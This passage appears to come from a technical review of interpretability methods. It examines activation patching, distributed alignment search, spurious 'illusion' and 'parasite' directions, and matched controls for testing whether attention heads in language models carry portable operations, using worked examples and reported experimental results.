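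Their second model, which passes the entity from one position to the next, shows how much the choice of donor matters. In one experiment, the donor had a different starting entity but the same relations, so the predicted final answer was always the donor's own. Patching the 5th position produced that answer in 73.4% of cases. In another experiment, they moved the vector for an early entity to position 12, where the next relation was different. The entity predicted from this new relation reached an average probability of 0.336, compared with 0.037 for the entity that had followed in the original run. Although its number is smaller and the two measures aren't directly comparable, the second experiment is better evidence that the model applies whichever relation comes next.

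### The same answer from a sum or its parts

A correct third answer is evidence that a site holds a certain variable, or at least something that later layers use as that variable. It does not show how the network computed what the site holds, or even whether the computation was complete.

In the three-number network, Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that if every swap works, the network has combined $x$ and $y$ into their sum at the site. But a site that stores 4 and 5 separately would also pass, because later layers could add them to the recipient's 3 and get 12. Swapping the whole site gives the same output in both cases for every pair of inputs, so more swaps of this kind would not distinguish them. To do that, a researcher would have to divide the site. If some part of it carries $x$ alone, swapping that part into the recipient (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

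Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a learned alignment map to search a trained network for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They reached an IIA of 100%, but they found that the site held a separate representation of each word and no stored entailment relation. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, they also reached 100% for both equalities, but there they could not break the equalities down into the individual symbols. Only this further analysis revealed the difference, because the IIA was the same in both networks.

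Explaining the computation takes other experiments, because the swaps of "two days" and "Monday" would have given the same results if the model had added the numbers in some other way. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write to the part of the vector holding the answer, and found 28, about 0.2% of the total. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers, and each group contributes the sum's position within its cycle.

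## Searched subspaces and learned maps

In the hand-built equality network, we knew in advance which two neurons held the left equality. In trained networks, a variable seldom lines up with particular neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on the same task in which no set of neurons matched the two equalities, although a rotated set of coordinates did. Researchers therefore often use an optimiser to search for the part of a vector that holds a variable.

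Searching for a subspace makes a successful patch less surprising. Suppose the search finds a working subspace in 90% of networks that compute the variable and in 80% of networks that don't. Success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, even if the subspace has a single dimension and the swap had to produce an answer that neither prompt gives.

### How distributed alignment search works

The simplest subspace is a single direction, a vector $v$ of length 1. To patch only this direction from a donor activation $h_d$ into a recipient activation $h_r$, a researcher computes

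$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_r + (v\cdot h_d - v\cdot h_r)\,v.$$

The result has the donor's value along $v$ and the recipient's values in every perpendicular direction.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it as learning an orthogonal matrix and matching the variable to $k$ of the rotated coordinates. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

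1. Choose a site, a variable of the proposed algorithm, and the number $k$.
2. Run a recipient and a donor prompt, and multiply both activation vectors by the current matrix.
3. Replace $k$ coordinates of the recipient's rotated vector with the donor's, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the matrix to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
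5. Repeat with many pairs of prompts, then measure IIA on new pairs.

The matrix is trained to produce the same result that researchers later count as evidence. Testing it on new pairs shows whether it has memorised its training examples, but not whether it produces the right answers through a mechanism the network never uses.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed how such a route can arise. Patching along $v$ changes the output as intended only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and movement along $v$ affects the output. But these two properties can come from different parts of $v$. One part, which they call causally disconnected, may vary with the input but have no effect on the output. Another, which they call dormant, could affect the output but normally stays constant.

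The longer version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) has an example with three hidden units. The network computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3,$$

so its output always equals its input. The information travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ copies the input but nothing reads it, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always 0. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$.

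| Patched part | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly without changing $h_3$. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch splits this difference, adding 2 to each of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The change in $h_1$ doesn't affect the output, but $h_2$ is now active and adds 4 to it. Patching either unit alone has no effect, so the patch works only because it combines them.

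An objective that depends only on the output doesn't favour $h_3$ over the combined direction. More pairs of inputs wouldn't change this, because both patches return the donor's $x$ every time.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the indirect-object circuit, where heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the later name movers which of the two name positions to avoid. In a typical pair of prompts, Mary and John go to a store, and both prompts end with "John gave a book to". They differ only in which name comes first in the opening sentence, and the answer to both is "Mary". If a patch transfers only the position of the repeated name, the model should answer "John", so the wiring doesn't guarantee success.

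They trained one direction in the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that the training sentences did not. The score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the logit lead of "Mary" over "John", so 100% means the two logits are equal.

| Patched part | Reduction in the lead | Answers flipped |
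|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole hidden vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's hidden vector has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions cannot affect that output. When the researchers removed the part of the trained direction that lay in these dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Patching the whole hidden vector, which includes the trained direction, moved the answer slightly the wrong way.

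They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so this is the best evidence that the search can succeed whatever the MLP does.

Removing the disconnected part of the residual stream direction, by contrast, made little difference. The researchers had to approximate that part, since every direction in the stream can affect some later component, so they counted as connected only the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries read. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The search had no access to this second direction, so the agreement independently supports the trained direction.

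### Why MLP layers are riskier

Suppose a component A sends a signal through the residual stream to a later component B, and an MLP between them plays no part in the task. The MLP still reads the stream, so its hidden layer contains traces of the signal, many of them in dimensions with no effect. Its output matrix can also write almost any vector to the stream, so some hidden direction would produce the signal B responds to. Combining a direction that carries a trace with the one that produces the signal gives a direction that works when patched, although the MLP normally contributes nothing to the task.

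Makelov and colleagues expect this arrangement to be common because circuits often connect components several layers apart, though their argument is informal. A patch to the residual stream at the last position is safer because everything earlier layers pass on at that position goes through the patched vector, so the signal can't bypass the patch as it bypasses the MLP.

The group found the same pattern in factual recall, using GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it made the model give the other fact's answer. Again the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole hidden vector did almost nothing. They also proved that for each such patch, there is an edit to the MLP's weights that produces the same output at the patched token. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that fact editing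 works at layers where causal tracing shows little effect, since the edit may create a pathway instead of changing a stored fact.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that there is no reason to expect a network's real representations to exclude dimensions that later components ignore, so a disconnected part doesn't show that a direction is spurious.

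They apply the test to $h_3$, the direction that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-unit network. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

This result depends on a detail. Wu and colleagues leave the connected part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. We can work out both versions for both directions:

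| Direction | Effect kept, without rescaling | Effect kept, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 20% | 100% |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 40% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the correct direction looks worse than the artificial one. With rescaling, both pass, because the network has a single output, so only one line in the hidden space affects it, and the connected parts of both directions lie on that line. Neither version of the test correctly distinguishes the directions in this network. The 2023 paper calls the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, which gives the test more information, and the result with random weights doesn't depend on the test.

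Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They count flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and argue that a reduction in the logit lead can be misleading. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves, yet the model behaves as before. This warning about the score is fair, but the lead in these prompts averages about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is about 1.6 logits. The 2023 paper had already noted that three such components together would reliably change the answer.

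The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. A direction trained on a single pair of facts only has to make the model return the donor's answer, which is the one-step algorithm that fits every network. Such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts, so the experiment shows less about searches that use many examples, though it is still a warning against training on very few.

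The two groups, which share Geiger as an author, disagree less than their exchange suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced the signal to the attention heads of layer 8, whose combined output reached about 48%, though no single head scored above 0%. Both groups therefore trust the residual stream result, and neither infers a mechanism from the MLP result.

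### A theorem about unrestricted maps

An orthogonal matrix is one kind of alignment map. In general, a researcher can apply any invertible function to the activations, swap some of the new coordinates, and apply the inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the function, any algorithm for a task matches any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

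- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the remaining layers give it.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the order of computation, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
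- The network solves the task.

These are weak requirements for a large network. The group also proved that untrained transformers almost surely satisfy the second if their weights and activations are exact real numbers.

The proof constructs the match layer by layer, but a single swap illustrates the idea. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to the equality task without computing either equality. Because each activation vector identifies its input, a map can rewrite the vector as a pair containing the truth value of the left equality and a label for the input. The recipient 1, 1, 2, 2 becomes (true, "1122") and the donor 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes (false, "1234").

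Swapping the first entry gives (false, "1122"). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation vector. By the third assumption, some vectors make the network answer "false", as the algorithm predicts, and the map can use one of these. The same method works for every other combination. The first assumption ensures that there are always enough unused vectors, because there are uncountably many vectors and only countably many combinations.

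Every swap now succeeds, but the map computes the left equality when it rewrites the vector, and it determines the patched answer by where it sends the new pair. The network only turns the resulting vector into the word "false".

### Maps trained on untrained networks

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. They used reversible neural networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from their output, and made them more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

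They started with a three-layer MLP trained on the equality task. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network holds the equalities earlier and then combines them. With the more powerful maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The conclusion about where the network holds the equalities therefore depended on the choice of map.

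They then trained maps for an MLP with random weights. With the most powerful map, interventions on its first layer reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five attempts. The network had learned nothing, so even one such result is evidence against treating a high IIA as proof of a mechanism.

The language-model experiments used the name task and the Pythia models, a family trained in several sizes, with copies saved throughout training. The proposed algorithm's only variable is whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

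| Pythia models | Can the model do the task? | IIA with a powerful map |
|---|---|---|
| untrained, 31M to 410M parameters | no | near-perfect |
| trained, 31M and 70M | no | lower, but the map still aligns the algorithm |
| trained, 160M and 410M | yes | near-perfect |

The first two rows go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The 410M model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. With orthogonal maps, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

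Success with the eight-layer map was about equally likely whether or not the model could do the task, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it provides almost no evidence. Success with an orthogonal map is stronger evidence, but earlier studies sometimes found above-chance results with orthogonal maps on random networks too. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of orthogonal maps occasionally exceeded the model's accuracy.

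### Existence, learnability and generalisation

One of the equality experiments failed. Its algorithm copies the first symbol into a variable and then computes the answer from that copy and the other three symbols. IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, which is about chance for two possible answers. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers contain the first symbol and that the map was too small to use it.

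This result is consistent with the theorem, because a perfect map can exist even if training can't find it. Constructing the map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and every input. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

A map that training finds may also fail on new inputs. The successful maps worked on unseen test sentences, but when the group trained on one set of names and tested on another in the name task, IIA was low. A researcher who tested only on new sentences with familiar names would have missed this failure.

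| Question | Answer from the theorem and experiments |
|---|---|
| Does a perfect map exist? | Yes, whenever the five assumptions hold |
| Can training find a good one? | Often, even for untrained networks, but not for the copied first symbol |
| Does it work on new inputs? | On new sentences with familiar names, but poorly with new names |

Testing a direction on new names is therefore useful, but passing the test is not enough. The MLP direction found by Makelov and colleagues kept its effect on new names and templates because the stream that the MLP reads did contain information about name order. But the direction was misleading about how the MLP uses that information.

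### Cheap implementation, useful explanation

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues has a precedent in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system carries out a computation whenever we can map its states onto the computation's states. By that standard, a rock that passes through a series of slightly different states carries out any computation with the same number of steps, because we can label the states to fit. David Chalmers and others answered that the mapping must also hold for the system's separate parts and for what would happen if those parts changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, because its maps also meet those causal demands.

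They accept that a network implements an algorithm if a map of any kind lets an experimenter predict the result of every swap. Implementation in this sense is easy to achieve. It gives control over the network, but it need not explain anything.

Saying that a circuit implements an algorithm can tell us little about how the circuit works. Their circuit answers the equality task in one step, without using the left equality it computes, but it still implements the natural algorithm if we define the right equality as "the left equality agrees with the final answer". To set the left equality to false under this definition, an experimenter has to replace the function that computes the answer with one that reads only the second pair of symbols, so the intervention adds the structure it was supposed to reveal.

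On their account, an explanation adds the ability to predict. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we should expect success with arrows too. The same explanation of a network supports this prediction only if the map uses representations that the network itself applies to new inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models handle changed versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

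The untrained Pythia models fail this standard. The algorithm predicts that they will complete the sentences with the right name, and they don't, even though IIA is near-perfect. A map that generalises to new patches may still give no information about what the unpatched network will do.

They are too optimistic in their supporting remark that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks. This was true for the copied first symbol, but the same kind of network learned nearly perfect maps for the two equalities and the name task. The difficulty of finding spurious maps therefore gives little protection.

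Sutter and colleagues are less sure which maps to allow. Using only linear maps avoids the trivial matches but assumes that networks store the variable linearly, and there is evidence that they store some variables nonlinearly. They share the intuition that the orthogonal maps gave more believable results for Pythia, but admit that they can't justify it formally.

### Several explanations and arbitrary tasks

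Méloux and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Even if each match were meaningful, a perfect IIA for one algorithm wouldn't rule out the others.

The three-unit network is a small example of this. Wu and colleagues read it as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two different ways, and on that reading neither successful direction is wrong. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a further claim that assigns each one its own separate part of the network.

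Researchers faced a similar problem with probes. A powerful enough classifier can learn to predict almost anything from a network's activations, so its success may reflect its own capacity. One remedy was the control task, which trains the same classifier to predict arbitrarily assigned labels. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied control tasks to learned interventions in CausalGym (2024), a benchmark based on linguistic tasks.

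A trained patch's success rate on the real task needs to be compared with its rate on an arbitrary task. If the rates are 95% and 90%, most of the patch's success comes from the flexibility of the search. If they are 95% and 10%, the network must be contributing something specific to the real task. Testing on an untrained network is a similar control, which keeps the task but removes what the network has learned. Neither control detects every spurious direction, because a trained network contains many real signals that a search can connect in the wrong way.

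### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that such wrong connections also occur with linear maps in the residual stream. They started from a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model following this rule would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

A competent model has a direction that distinguishes the gender of the subject, and another that makes a plural verb more likely. Let $g$ be the first coordinate, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let $n$ be the second, with negative values giving a singular verb. Suppose both prompts have $n = -2$. A linear map can use the coordinates

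$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 2g.$$

The recipient is about a man and has $z = (-1, 0)$. Swapping in $z_1 = 1$ from a donor about a woman gives $z = (1, 0)$. Translating back gives $n = z_2 + 2z_1 = 2$, which means a plural verb. The map makes the verb depend on the subject's gender, although the model treats the two separately.

Patching along a single rotated direction is more limited. If the two directions are perpendicular, such a patch can move $n$ by at most half the difference in $g$. Here it can raise $n$ from −2 to at most −1, which is still singular. The group proved that linear maps can always make such a connection when the prompts separate cleanly enough by gender and the model can be steered far enough. They proved the same for rotations under stricter conditions.

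The experiments used maps only slightly more general than rotations, each consisting of an orthogonal map followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. This was enough to impose the invented rule on Pythia-1B, with a much stronger effect than a rotation alone.

It is implausible that a model follows this rule, so the group also tested a plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits produce a carry. With 18 + 11 as the donor, which has no carry, a successful swap should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to locate the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right, but the slightly freer map located it.

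To see how, the researchers moved prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the change in the answer. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. If the model used this space to represent the carry, these two directions should be the same. The corresponding directions did match when the researchers trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject–verb agreement.

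They then removed the two dimensions from the residual stream. Accuracy on the sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% both for the intact model and, on average, after removing random pairs of dimensions. Other components may have compensated for some of the loss, but a model that relied on these dimensions for carrying should have done much worse. With the same kind of map, they could also use the difference between carry and no carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would not be expected from any algorithm for carrying.

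These results weaken the advice to search in the residual stream. Patching there prevents a signal from going around the patch, but both directions were inside the patched vector, and the map connected them. Wu and colleagues' main objection also doesn't apply to these results, because the direction for gender need not be disconnected from the output. The model may well use it to choose between "he" and "she". The connection made by the map is spurious because the model doesn't use gender to choose the number of the verb.

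## Matched controls for transfer between prompts

Because a search can connect unrelated signals, some researchers instead patch a fixed component, such as an attention head. But a head's output can carry several kinds of information at once. Suppose the donor prompt asks what time it is three hours after 5:00, and the recipient prompt asks for the time three hours before 5:00. If patching a head makes "8:00" more probable, the head may have carried the instruction to add, the finished answer, or general information about the donor prompt. Applying the donor's instruction to the recipient's 5:00 would also give the donor's answer, so the result alone can't separate these possibilities. Matched controls can help. These are additional patches that each keep one possible confounder and remove the content under test.

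### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used such controls on attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts came from five families of 25 each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. This makes 15 combinations of model and family, and about 8 of them received the full transfer test. Those 8 include every model and every family. Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

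- Necessity: setting the head's output to zero at every token harms one family of prompts more than the others.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which family or operation the prompt belongs to.
- Same-prompt repair: after zeroing the head, putting back its original output at some positions of the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation moves the answer towards the donor's operation, by more than the controls do. The patch must also change which answer ranks first.

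A head can pass the first three tests without representing an operation. For example, it might only copy the starting time to a later position. Removing it would worsen performance on clock questions, a classifier could recognise clock questions from its output, and restoring it would recover the lost performance.

Decodability was particularly easy to achieve. Classifiers identified the family with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Part of the repair result is also guaranteed, because restoring a head's output at every position recreates the original run. Only the split between prompt and answer positions is informative.

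### The time-arithmetic case

Zeroing the five heads chosen for clock questions in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (a change of 1 nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7). The largest drop for any other family of questions was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it at answer positions repaired 6%. The head therefore acts while the model reads the question, which makes it a good candidate for carrying the operation.

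Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a matched time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer 3.4 times as probable. On its own, this increase suggests that the patch transferred addition.

The control donor had the same operation as the recipient but a different surface form. Patching from it raised the donor's answer by 1.338 nats, even though there was no new operation to transfer. If the effects of context and operation add up, the operation contributed −0.129 nats, which is the addition donor's 1.209 minus the control's 1.338. Patching all five heads gave the same pattern, with 1.328 nats for the addition donor and 1.600 for the control. The addition patch also made distractors more probable, including impossible times.

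Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad prompt context. This is plausible for a first-layer head, which receives only the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Such a head could still have carried the word "after", but then the addition donor should have had the larger effect. The control's small advantage may be noise, since the study doesn't give complete uncertainty intervals for the head transfers, but either way there is no sign of an effect specific to addition.

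### What each control isolates

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Meaning of an equally large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation | a different prompt as donor | the change of operation | the patch moves prompt context |
| Same answer | the answer string | the donor's operation | the patch moves the answer or something tied to it |
| Same prompt | the patching procedure | every difference between the runs | the procedure itself disturbs the model |
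| Matched random | the size of the change | the donor's content | any disturbance of that size would do |

For the donor question "What is 4 + 5?", for example, "What is 3 × 3?" could serve as a same-answer control.

When the donor and recipient are different models, the same-prompt control must also account for the disturbance caused by combining two sets of weights. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patched between two training stages of a model and measured every effect relative to a transfer with the same input, which subtracts this disturbance. The patch favoured the predicted digit in 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer.

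In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads repaired most of their damage at prompt positions, and none passed the transfer test. These are the results for the single heads:

| Model and task | Repair at prompt positions | Change in the donor answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison, first head | 0.95 | −0.210 |
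| Llama, comparison, second head | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 0.95 | +0.126 |

Patching the Mistral comparison head increased the donor answer's lead over the correct answer by 0.236 nats, but a control with the same relation increased it by 0.279. Patching five heads in that model changed the top answer on 9.9% of prompts. Much of this effect may have been damage, because the share of prompts with the correct answer on top fell from 73.0% to 64.5%, and it fell further with a same-answer donor, from 72.5% to 60.0%.

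### Moving a rule without its tokens

A transfer effect can also persist when matched controls are added. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied a task in which the model sees three-word patterns and completes another. Under the rule ABA, "sun key" continues with "sun", and under ABB it continues with "key". Earlier work had identified three groups of attention heads for this task. The first abstracts the pattern, the second applies it and the third retrieves the answer. Wessel calls the second group induction heads.

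Wessel copied these heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The donor and recipient followed the same rule and shared their tokens, so copying a finished answer would have looked like success. In a second set of donors, the rule was the same but every token was different. A third condition patched random heads from outside the circuit. The accuracies for ABA, in percent, were:

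| Patch | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| All three groups, shared tokens | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Induction heads, shared tokens | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction heads, different tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Random heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

In Gemma, the donors with different tokens retained 37.5 of the 54 points gained with shared tokens, or 69%. They retained the whole gain in Llama and 52% in Qwen. Copying the donor's answer can't explain these gains, because that word was not in the recipient prompt.

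The result for all three groups is less clear. Wessel tested different tokens only with the induction heads, so the retrieval heads could have carried the answer itself. Wessel argues that this would have raised Gemma's accuracy to the donor's 99% instead of 87.5%, but an imperfect copy of the answer would also leave accuracy below 99%.

Another confounder is that the one-example prompts already show the rule, so the patch might only make the model follow the visible example more reliably. Wessel's experiment on prompts without examples largely rules this out. For each rule, Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many donor prompts and summed the averages to get a function vector, a single vector that stands for a task. Adding an enlarged copy of this vector to Gemma's residual stream raised accuracy from 1.0% to 86.0% for ABA and from 11.0% to 88.5% for ABB. Random vectors of the same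 size gave at most 0.5%.

If the vectors only made the model repeat one of the two words, the two accuracies could not add up to much more than 100%, because each prompt gets one answer. They add up to 174.5%, so the vectors must carry information about which rule to follow.

Another way to rule out copying is to choose donors whose own answer differs from the predicted one, as in the earlier swaps. With such donors, the main models in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) gave the predicted answer in 1,969 of 1,994 informative cases and the donor's answer in 12.

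### Changing one variable at a time

Instead of choosing a new control for each confounder, researchers can use a family of donors that each differ from the recipient in one respect. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this with small transformers trained to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit's position $D$ counts from 0 at the right, and the answer is

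$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

This formula suggests that the network computes the quotient $N/B^D$ as an intermediate step. Linear probes could read the quotient accurately at the token for $D$ ($R^2 = 0.96$), although they could also read much of this information in untrained networks. The researchers wanted to know whether the output positions retrieve the quotient or only $D$ from that token.

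Suppose the recipient has $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, so the quotient is 15.9 and the answer is 15. A donor with $N = 100$ and the same $B$ and $D$ has a quotient of 6.25 and an answer of 6. If the output positions retrieve the quotient, patching should change the answer to 6. If they retrieve only $D$, the answer should stay at 15. A donor that differs only in $D$ can't distinguish these accounts, because patching should produce the donor's answer under both.

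Darade and Thorat replaced only the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for $D$, at every layer. Across three trained networks, donors that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$ never changed the recipient's answer, while donors that differed only in $D$ produced the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore receive $D$ from this token, even though the quotient can also be decoded there. They could still compute a quotient themselves, since the experiment tested only what they receive from that token.

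A control is harder to interpret when it changes two things at once. Wang (2026), *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, redefines a familiar word in the prompt, for example "small means big", and then asks the model for a synonym of "small". The correct answer is "big", but the usual meaning suggests "tiny". The donor prompt had a neutral word in place of both occurrences of "small". Wang patched three positions: the word being defined, the word "big" in the definition, and the word in the question. This recovered between 0.92 and 1.06 of the lost preference for the correct answer in five models.

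Part of this success is nearly guaranteed, because the prompts differ only in the two occurrences of "small" and Wang patched both, at an early layer in some models. Patching those two positions alone recovered 0.89 in one model at layer 3 and 0.87 in another at layer 2.

Wang therefore tried donors from other items, such as a prompt defining a different word as "cold". Average recovery fell to between −0.58 and −4.16. In a narrower control, Wang kept the two matching patches and replaced only the vector at "big" with one from another item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model.

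The other items usually had different target words, so the control may have replaced "big" with "cold" in the definition. We would then expect the logit of the correct answer to drop, and it dropped by an extra 6.3 to 15.1. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the original vector at "big" had linked this meaning to this particular word. Wang acknowledges that separating the two explanations requires donors with the same target word. One could take the vector at "big" from a prompt that gives a different familiar word the meaning "big".

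### Setting a threshold in advance

A researcher also has to decide how much larger an effect should be than its control. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) set this threshold before running their experiment in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They studied questions with a hidden condition, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there.

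The donor prompt stated the condition explicitly. One recipient was the original question, and the other was a version in which the condition no longer applied. The patch replaced the last token's vector at a single layer. To pass, it had to move the gap between the answers' log-probabilities by more than 1 nat in the right direction on the original question, and by at most 1 nat in either direction on the other version. The results over 100 scenarios were:

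| Model | Condition applies | Condition removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +6.38 | −0.84 | pass |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.069 | +0.029 | fail |

This design varies the recipient instead of the donor. If the Qwen patch had carried only the finished answer "drive", it should have had a large effect on both versions. The threshold can still mislead because it applies to averages, where large effects in opposite directions could cancel. Li and colleagues mention a control with shuffled donors but report no result for it. They also wrote prompts in which a neutral sentence replaces the stated condition. Using those as donors would show how much of the 6.38 nats comes simply from adding a sentence.

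Using random controls also requires deciding what counts as the same size. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) found that two patches can have the same vector length, or change the output probabilities by the same overall amount, and still affect the answer differently. In one example, selected after the fact, whether a patch counted as a successful transfer depended on what was matched.

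### When a transfer fails

A failed transfer is evidence against a portable operation only if the test would probably have detected one. Darade and Thorat's experiment meets this condition, because donors that differed in $D$ worked almost every time through the same route and with the same code. The failures for $N$ and $B$ therefore count as evidence against a portable operation.

Quirke had to look for positive controls elsewhere. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, adding the same vector left the success rate at 0.00. The heads were tested in the same situation, since every transfer prompt already asked for another operation. A head could therefore hold an operation that works in an open prompt and still fail the test. Wessel's successful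 patches were not tested against a competing instruction.

Quirke's other positive control did involve a competing instruction. A small transformer learned to add and subtract modulo 10 in three separate training runs. In one run, the network stored the operation compactly in the residual stream. Intervening there raised the rate of overriding the prompt from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random control of the same size reached 0.33. The other two runs formed no strong carrier of this kind, so they can't be used to judge the method's sensitivity. Even the successful run tested a direction in a toy model's residual stream rather than the output of an attention head in a large model.

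Quirke doesn't claim that portable operations are absent. They might be in MLPs, the residual stream or groups of heads. The controls give much firmer evidence about clock times, where they explain away an apparent success, than about the heads that had no effect.

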